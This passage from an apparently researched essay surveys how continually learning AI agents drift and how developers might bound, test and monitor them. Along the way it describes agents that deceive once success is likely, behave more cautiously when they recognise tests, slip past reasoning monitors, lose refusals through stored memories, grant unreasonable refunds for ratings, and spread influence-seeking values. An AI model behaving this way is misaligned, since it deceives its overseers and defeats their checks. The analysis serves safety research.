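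Another approach is to predict an agent's behaviour from the data it is about to learn from. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) generated 6,575 small datasets that read like ordinary training material but cause some unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. They showed 64 of these to machine learning researchers, who identified a behaviour that the data caused in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A leading language model was right in 86%, although larger models were not reliably better. Having people read an agent's training data is therefore a weak safeguard on its own, at least when the side effects are as obscure as these.

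### Sensitive paths and hidden end points

Forecasts work only if similar agents with similar experiences end up behaving similarly. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that learning systems may be chaotic, so that tiny differences grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast starts at 1% of the full range of behaviour and doubles every week, the forecast becomes useless in under seven weeks. Measuring the agent's starting state ten times more precisely would add only about three weeks.

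In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how sensitive neural networks are to small changes during training. They copied a partly trained network, altered the copy slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the two networks diverge. This sensitivity faded quickly as training went on, and pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable. The distance between the two networks did not grow exponentially.

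This is encouraging, because agents in use normally start from a pre-trained network. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pre-training sometimes reduced it. Kwok and colleagues compared the networks' weights, losses and internal activity, but did not compare their safety.

A second obstacle is that an agent may have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. Users can make an attractor harder to leave by rewarding the behaviour typical of it. Every copy tested in a sandbox may settle into a harmless attractor, so the tests may never reveal a dangerous one. If one history in 10,000 led to the dangerous attractor, 300 sandbox runs would miss it 97% of the time, but about 100 of a million separately learning copies would reach it. An attacker could also search deliberately for a history that leads there.

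Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to choose forms of learning that are easier to predict. Under a contractive update rule, two slightly different copies of an agent grow more alike when they have the same experiences. If each update shrank the difference between them by 10%, about 12% of it would remain after 20 updates. But the agent would also gradually lose what its earlier experience had taught it.

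They also suggest stopping an agent from gaining experience beyond the period that forecasts reliably cover, and pausing or reversing its learning when forecasts begin to fail. Developers could then use measurements to decide how much an agent may learn between inspections.

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that any general-purpose learner may have to be chaotic, have multiple attractors, or both, and they call for experiments to find out. By their own argument, though, experiments can reveal a dangerous attractor but can't prove that none exists.

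They answer four other views:

- **Output filters are enough.** Filters remain useful against plainly harmful text, but they may miss a new ability or catch it too late.
- **Testers could run a full set of tests after each update, as in traditional online learning.** This works for systems with a few well-defined tasks, but not for a general-purpose agent that learns separately for each user.
- **Developers already fine-tune and attack models before release to see what they might become.** Those tests don't take account of the particular experiences a released agent will have.
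- **Users already build new kinds of agent that nobody could have tested in advance.** Many of these agents also learn, so testing their trajectories would be part of the solution.

### Faults that accumulate

An agent can pass every inspection and still become less safe. According to Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal's Alignment Drift Hypothesis, this can happen when an AI system goes through many changes and imperfect tests screen each one, because the faults that remain are those the tests miss.

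Suppose each round of learning has a 2% chance of creating a fault, and tests catch 90% of faults. The chance of a missed fault is then 0.2% per round. The chance of at least one missed fault is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%, over 100 rounds, and about 63% over 500. Composer, which is updated every five hours, would go through 100 rounds in about three weeks.

Whether faults accumulate depends largely on why the tests miss them. If each later inspection had an independent 90% chance of catching an old fault, few faults would last long, and the chance that the agent had one at any given time would stay near 0.2%. But faults that the tests don't cover at all do accumulate, and repeating the same tests won't find them, so testers need to vary the tests.

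Slower drift may or may not reduce the risk that people fail to notice a change in time to undo it. For example, if a developer halves the size of each update, the agent might take 200 rounds instead of 100 to gain the same capability.

| What happens when updates are half as large | Chance of a fault per round | Share of faults caught | Chance of at least one missed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each round is as likely to create a fault as before | 2% | 90% | 33% |
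| The chance of a fault halves | 1% | 90% | 18% |
| The chance halves and faults are easier to catch | 1% | 95% | 10% |

If halving the drift per round only halves the chance of a fault, the same total risk is spread over twice as many rounds. Slower drift lowers the risk per unit of capability only if it creates fewer faults for the same gain or makes them easier to catch. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, a model trained at a very low learning rate learned nearly all of its coding task with much less misalignment, which suggests that slower drift can create fewer faults. A developer could also keep the updates the same size and use longer gaps between them to run better tests. If those tests caught 95% of faults, the risk of missing one over 100 rounds would fall to about 10%.

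*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how safety changed in agents that kept learning, although it did not set out to test the hypothesis. Small language models that trained themselves on coding problems they invented became gradually less safe over 200 steps.

A customer service agent that learned through its memory changed abruptly. Shao and colleagues tested its safety every ten rounds and found it stable until it collapsed at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings.

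Repairs only partly restored safe behaviour. Further safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. In a coding agent, lessons stored in memory had cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat memories as references, not rules, raised the rate only to 66.9%. Deleting the memory or restoring a checkpoint would be more thorough.

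Gradual changes are easy to miss if testers compare each version only with the one before. Suppose an agent starts with a refusal rate of 95% and loses half a point with each update. If testers use 1,000 new prompts each time, the difference between two successive results has a standard error of about 1 point, so they can't reliably detect a half-point drop. After 20 updates the rate is 85%, and a comparison with the original version makes the decline obvious.

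Testers also need to know how much an agent's behaviour would change anyway. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) measured traits, such as a preference for a particular animal, while models trained on data that did not express them. Some traits became more common, some became less common, and some rose briefly and then fell back towards their starting level. Comparing the agent with a copy trained on neutral data would help testers tell such fluctuations from the effects of what the agent had just learned.

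### Abilities that do not show in behaviour

An agent's capabilities can also grow while its behaviour stays the same, because it may have no reason to use a new ability. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for a successful deception and loses 9 if someone catches it. Deception raises its expected score only when the chance of success is above 90%. While that chance rises from 50% to 89%, the agent behaves honestly, even if it considers deceiving people every time. At 91% it starts to deceive them. Anyone watching only its behaviour would see a sudden change, although its skill had grown steadily.

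To notice a new skill, testers have to get the agent to use it in a safe setting, which works only if the agent does its best. There is evidence that some current models can recognise tests and behave differently in them.

An agent's written reasoning may reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads this reasoning in agents based on the model Kimi K2.5. The monitor would have prevented 56 of 79 harmful outputs, while wrongly flagging 11 of 113 safe cases. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when it had changed its tools. A faulty tool can do harm even when the agent's reasoning for using it looks harmless.

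Barez suggests looking inside the network instead. If researchers knew, for example, which 50 features (patterns of internal activity) produce refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates. This might take less work than trying many prompts, and could reveal damage before the agent's behaviour changed. But researchers have no mature methods for following features through learning. Such checks would also be better at detecting the loss of a known safeguard than a new ability that nobody has thought to look for.

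### When tests become part of training

An agent that learns from everything it does can learn from its tests too. Barez warns that it may learn to pass them instead of learning to be safe. CodeBot, his imaginary coding assistant, might come to associate formal wording and systematic probing with tests, and become more cautious with testers than with ordinary users. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone. Chan adds that the risk is greatest when feedback is implicit, because the agent then learns from the test itself.

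Das and colleagues prevented this by switching off learning during the safety tests and never showing the agent its safety scores. But test results can also influence an agent through its developers. If they train it on the questions it failed and then repeat the test, a pass may mean only that it has learned those questions. Even if they only discard versions that fail, they favour versions that pass, including any with faults the test can't detect.

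Developers could keep some tests separate from those they use to guide corrections. They would have to keep adding new ones, because a reserved test becomes less independent each time developers make a correction in response to it. Chan notes that current evaluations are already too expensive to run continually.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's models developed a harmless habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which grew through training. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff first clearly noticed the habit in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, so staff checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem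 especially alarming at the time.

Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and a new investigation found the first clue to the cause. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in the rest.

Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers the model had given to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward for a nerdy style tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. This reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions grew by nearly the same proportion when that personality wasn't in use. Some of the model's answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, had become examples for later fine-tuning, which made the habit stronger.

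OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them, which suppresses the habit but does not remove it from the model's weights. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that this instruction was visible on GitHub before OpenAI explained it, and that it also banned mentions of raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

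About four months passed between the first measurements and the first correction. An agent that updated every five hours would update nearly 600 times in that period. This habit was also unusually easy to investigate, because staff could count a few words and compare separate releases.

A change in honesty would be much harder to measure. Ye and colleagues, citing Anthropic, describe a dataset of business skills that made Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest after deployment. The discovery helped Anthropic improve the training of the next version.

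### Older checkpoints as judges

An earlier checkpoint doesn't change, so developers can use it as a fixed judge of later versions. *Consent-Based RL*, an online proposal, would have a language model approve each of its attempts at a task before developers train it on that attempt. The original checkpoint and several later ones would judge every attempt. If any of them disagreed, a person would examine the attempt, and developers would investigate what had happened in training between those checkpoints.

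Suppose an agent learning to make fast deliveries saves time by driving over pedestrians. The original model would reject that attempt, so the agent would not learn from it.

The method is weaker when the newer model has learned new concepts. Suppose the delivery agent hits a box with a person inside, and only the newer model can recognise that the person is there. The original model approves because it can't recognise the person. If the newer model has also learned to accept hitting the box, both models approve and no one is alerted. A disagreement appears only if some checkpoint could recognise the person but had not yet learned to accept hitting the box.

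The proposal replies that the newer model might still disapprove of what training had led it to do, as a smoker may disapprove of smoking. It also suggests that developers could train the original model to predict the environment, so that it learned the same concepts without being rewarded for bad actions. The proposal reports no experiments on either idea.

A commenter objects that the agent would learn to make its attempts look good to the judge. Another thinks this danger is greater with a language model than with a delivery robot, because a language model is much better at influencing a judge that reads text.

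Judging attempts one at a time could also miss their combined effect, as with CodeBot's sessions. An older model would probably not reject an answer for mentioning one goblin. The proposal suggests asking the judge which personality traits each attempt would reinforce, and Ye and colleagues' results give some hope that a language model could do this. Judges would still need to compare whole batches of attempts to see how often a behaviour occurred.

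## What a limit on weight updates leaves out, and what it costs

Most of the limits described so far act on an agent's weights. The behaviour of an agent with frozen weights can still change through what it reads during a long session, the notes it keeps between sessions, the tools it acquires and what it learns from other copies of itself.

In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's performance can improve from changes to its instructions alone. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, by reinforcement learning. Every six weight updates, a second model studied some of Qwen's attempts and edited Qwen's instructions. One task was HoVer-hard, in which Qwen writes a search query to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. The table gives its success rate with each combination of weights and instructions.

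| | Original instructions | Edited instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.6% | 10.6% |
| Trained weights | 11.6% | 21.2% |

The edited instructions alone added 8 points, almost as much as the trained weights alone. This comparison somewhat overstates the instructions' relative contribution, because the weights had been trained to work with them. Ordinary reinforcement learning with fixed instructions was on track to reach about 17%. An outside model, GPT-5.2, wrote the edits, so the result doesn't show what an agent could learn from its own notes. The SEABench agents did learn from their own edits, and they gained 11.5 points on their test tasks.

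An overseer could easily miss gains of this kind. In a test on medical questions, Tiwari and colleagues measured KL divergence without the edited instructions, so that it reflected only changes in the weights. By this measure, one model drifted about a third as far as it did under ordinary reinforcement learning, and it earned a higher reward. Developers could meet a limit on weight drift by moving some of the learning into text. To count that learning, they would have to measure drift with the agent's instructions and memories in place.

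### Limiting change outside the weights

A developer can cap the length of a session exactly. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens can hold up to half an hour of computer use recorded as screenshots. 10 million tokens hold about six hours, and 10 billion hold eight months. An agent loses what it learned in a session when the session ends, but this gives little protection if the session lasts longer than the time between inspections.

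Stored memories build up across sessions, but a developer can log and cap every write. In an illustrative case from *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post by HunterJay, an agent does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each. That is roughly 6,000 words a day, which one person could read in 24 minutes at 250 words a minute. Reading the memories of 1,000 copies that learn separately would take 400 hours a day, or 50 full-time reviewers.

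The length of a note is a poor guide to its effect. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* gives two examples of beliefs an agent might store: which folder a report belongs in, and that AI agents are a type of person. Both fit on one line, but the second could change whom the agent tries to help.

Testers can measure a note's effect by giving the agent the same prompts with and without it. Suppose a note cuts the agent's refusals of a risky request from 95% to 60%. The drift in that situation is 0.56 nats. "Trust Region Policy Optimization" limited the average drift to 0.01 nats per update. The developer could hold back new notes until they pass such a test. Testers would also have to check the notes' combined effect. The same comparison works for memories that people can't read, as long as the developer can switch them off.

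Tools are harder to introduce gradually than weight updates. An access key either works or it doesn't, so the agent may gain a new ability without first showing a weak form of it. The number of new tools or lines of code is a poor guide to what the agent can do with them. A developer can instead keep each new tool in a sandbox until someone has reviewed it, and control the agent's permissions separately. This limits how often the agent's abilities jump, but not how large each jump is.

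Sharing lessons between copies of an agent multiplies what each one can learn. If 1,000 copies each add one lesson a day to a common memory, every copy can draw on 1,000 new lessons a day. The developer would need to cap what each copy receives as well as what it writes, or test each lesson on a few copies before the rest can use it.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives coding agents that share one instruction file as an early example of such sharing. It also cites an argument by Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, that values which favour long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give an agent a reason to pass them on. Text is easier to inspect than weights, but an agent whose learning is all in text files could copy those files to another system without stealing any weights.

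### Agents that choose what to learn

An agent that chooses its own tasks partly sets its own rate of learning, even if a developer caps the number of updates. In the earlier example of a single rewarded act, the average change per update was p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the agent performs the act. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%. In this simple case, an agent that chose tasks it could do half the time would learn about 25 times as much per update as one that chose tasks it could do 1% of the time.

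Notes can also speed up learning in the weights. Tiwari and colleagues trained a smaller model on a path-finding puzzle that it almost never solved. With ordinary reinforcement learning, its reward stayed near zero for roughly 250 updates. With edited instructions, it began to earn measurable reward after about 50. The instructions helped with only a few puzzles at first, but reinforcement learning could then update the weights using those successes. An overseer who relied on ordinary training to predict when the model would start to improve would have had about 50 updates to prepare instead of 250.

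The choice of data matters too. Developers can select training material with safety in mind, but an agent in use learns whatever its work rewards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to people who become less honest about how they spend their time when they are paid by the hour. An agent might also find information that developers deliberately left out of its original training data. A filter could block some of it, but harmful material is harder to recognise when it arrives piece by piece than when a developer can check a whole dataset. If the agent largely directs its own training, the developer may not have a chance to withhold an update.

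Limits on behavioural drift or measured capability depend less on these choices than a limit on weight updates does, because they apply no matter how the agent learned.

### The price of a tight limit

A tight limit also slows useful learning. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) measured this in a language model trained to satisfy checkable constraints in its instructions. Ordinary training made the model's answers worse in other ways. A KL penalty (β = 0.05) kept their quality at the original score of 3.98, but the constraint score rose only from 22.22 to 23.00. Another training method, CALIF, raised the constraint score to 28.78, with quality at 4.01.

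*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change. The penalty therefore restricts useful changes along with harmful ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that stronger penalties kept a small model closer to its reference but restricted its exploration. A method that suppressed only the updates where the reward model was unreliable reached a higher peak score for true quality, at a moderate distance from the reference.

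In other experiments, limiting change did little harm to performance. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) compared several training methods with and without a KL penalty and found relatively little difference. Without the penalty, GRPO became more accurate but less efficient. Schreiber and Goldstein's slow-learning model also lost little of its coding skill. The harm probably depends on how much a model has to change to learn the task, so results on one task are weak evidence about another.

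Tiwari and colleagues also trained a model on three tasks in a row. On the second, predicting the output of computer code, the model started at 18.5%. It reached 20.4% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 20.2% with a light KL penalty. The penalty reduced the gain only slightly, but the gain was just 1.9 points without it. With instructions that kept changing, the model reached 40.6%.

Unrestricted training also has drawbacks. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes growing evidence that models trained on right-or-wrong rewards give less varied answers. They become more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but with many attempts they may solve fewer problems than the original model. A KL penalty is one remedy.

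Training can also make a model worse at learning later tasks. After ordinary reinforcement learning on maths, Tiwari and colleagues' model fell to about 0% on HoVer-hard and stayed there through a further round of training. A model whose instructions had changed along with its weights learned HoVer-hard almost as well as a model without the earlier training. The researchers attribute this to smaller drift, but on maths the two methods had produced about the same drift for the same reward, so something else may explain the difference.

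A limit can preserve faults as well as skills. Suppose the tested version makes a certain mistake 20% of the time, and the developer gives a reward of −1 for it and 0 for anything else. Under the KL penalty as written, training would cut the mistake to 0.2% with β at 0.2, but only to 3.3% with β at 0.5 and 8.4% with β at 1. The penalty pulls the agent back towards the mistake because the mistake is part of its tested behaviour. One potential safety benefit of continual learning is that developers could quickly retrain an agent when it misbehaves in a new situation, and tight limits weaken that benefit. Developers could also correct the reference model, but they would then have to test the corrected version.

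### Whether notes can replace changes to the weights

Restricting weight updates would be less of a drawback if agents could learn most of what they need from text, and HunterJay argues that they can. An agent would keep short memories always in view and store longer documentation on disk to consult when needed. In the example of 10,000 tokens a day, half a million tokens of space would last 50 days. By then the developer might have released a better model, which could condense the old notes and continue from them. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

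In this scheme, an agent learns the details of a job through text, and its general intelligence improves only when a new model comes out. That would help overseers, because weight changes would arrive in separate releases that they could test. HunterJay has not tried the proposed method of training models to write better memories.

Steven Byrnes thinks text can't support what he calls open-ended continual learning, in which an agent keeps inventing new fields that build on earlier ones. He doubts that language models can do this at all, but if they can, he expects them to need continual weight changes.

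In the comments on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes imagines training a model on data with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that it couldn't build on the ideas in them. The model processes text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of earlier ones. It must understand matrices before it can understand eigenvectors, and Byrnes thinks the subject has more such steps than the model has layers. A student's brain changes as she studies, so a page that meant nothing in the first week makes sense later. The model's weights stay the same, so it has to work out the whole subject again for every token it writes.

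A commenter replied that a model could work out an idea over many tokens and write an explanation that its early layers could use immediately, and that reinforcement learning might teach it to do this. Byrnes answered that the model's notes are just more text, like the textbooks, and that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. The commenter still thought the approach was plausible, and added that automating AI research might not require new ideas on the scale of linear algebra.

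An NVIDIA research blog post makes a similar case for weight changes. It compares updating a model's weights as it reads to changing a brain, and retrieving stored text to consulting a notepad. NVIDIA expects retrieval to remain useful for details, but it expects an agent's productivity to depend mostly on what the agent has learned in its weights.

Nobody has run Byrnes's experiment, and the available results don't settle the question. Tiwari and colleagues found that almost all the gain in maths came from changes to the weights, which raised accuracy from 20.0% to 47.2%. That seems to support Byrnes, but they suspect that their starting model for maths was poor at following instructions. The HoVer-hard gains don't refute him, because the edited instructions mostly contained practical advice, such as using the exact titles of Wikipedia articles. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning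 for LLMs* argues that existing tests don't show whether a system has absorbed new information well enough to combine it with what it already knew, and introduces ImprintBench to test this.

### Pressure to loosen the limits

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents whose weights can drift without limit, mainly because the dangers of such unreadable updates give them reason to be cautious. It considers this especially unlikely if text or other readable alternatives can automate most white-collar jobs, since companies would then have less reason to release these agents.

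Keeping separate weights for each user also has practical drawbacks. A commenter on *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* points out that a company doing this could no longer send a request to whichever machine was idle. HunterJay adds that users might have to retrain their personal versions whenever a new model came out. These objections apply less to a system like Cursor's Composer, in which all users share the same updated weights.

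The value of learning on the job creates pressure to loosen these limits. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* compares a model without lasting memory to a knowledgeable person with severe amnesia, who could follow written instructions but would struggle in most office jobs. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that once continual learning is common, open-source developers will release agents with unbounded updates. If these agents were much more capable than bounded ones, companies that had preferred limits might abandon them.

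Companies might also keep such agents mostly internal, as in the snapshot arrangement described earlier, and use them where readable notes may not be enough, such as in cancer research. According to the essay, this is plausible if open-source competition doesn't force a wider release and regulators don't press companies to keep their internal and public systems similar. A rule meant to narrow the gap between the two could therefore lead a company either to restrict its internal agent or to release it.
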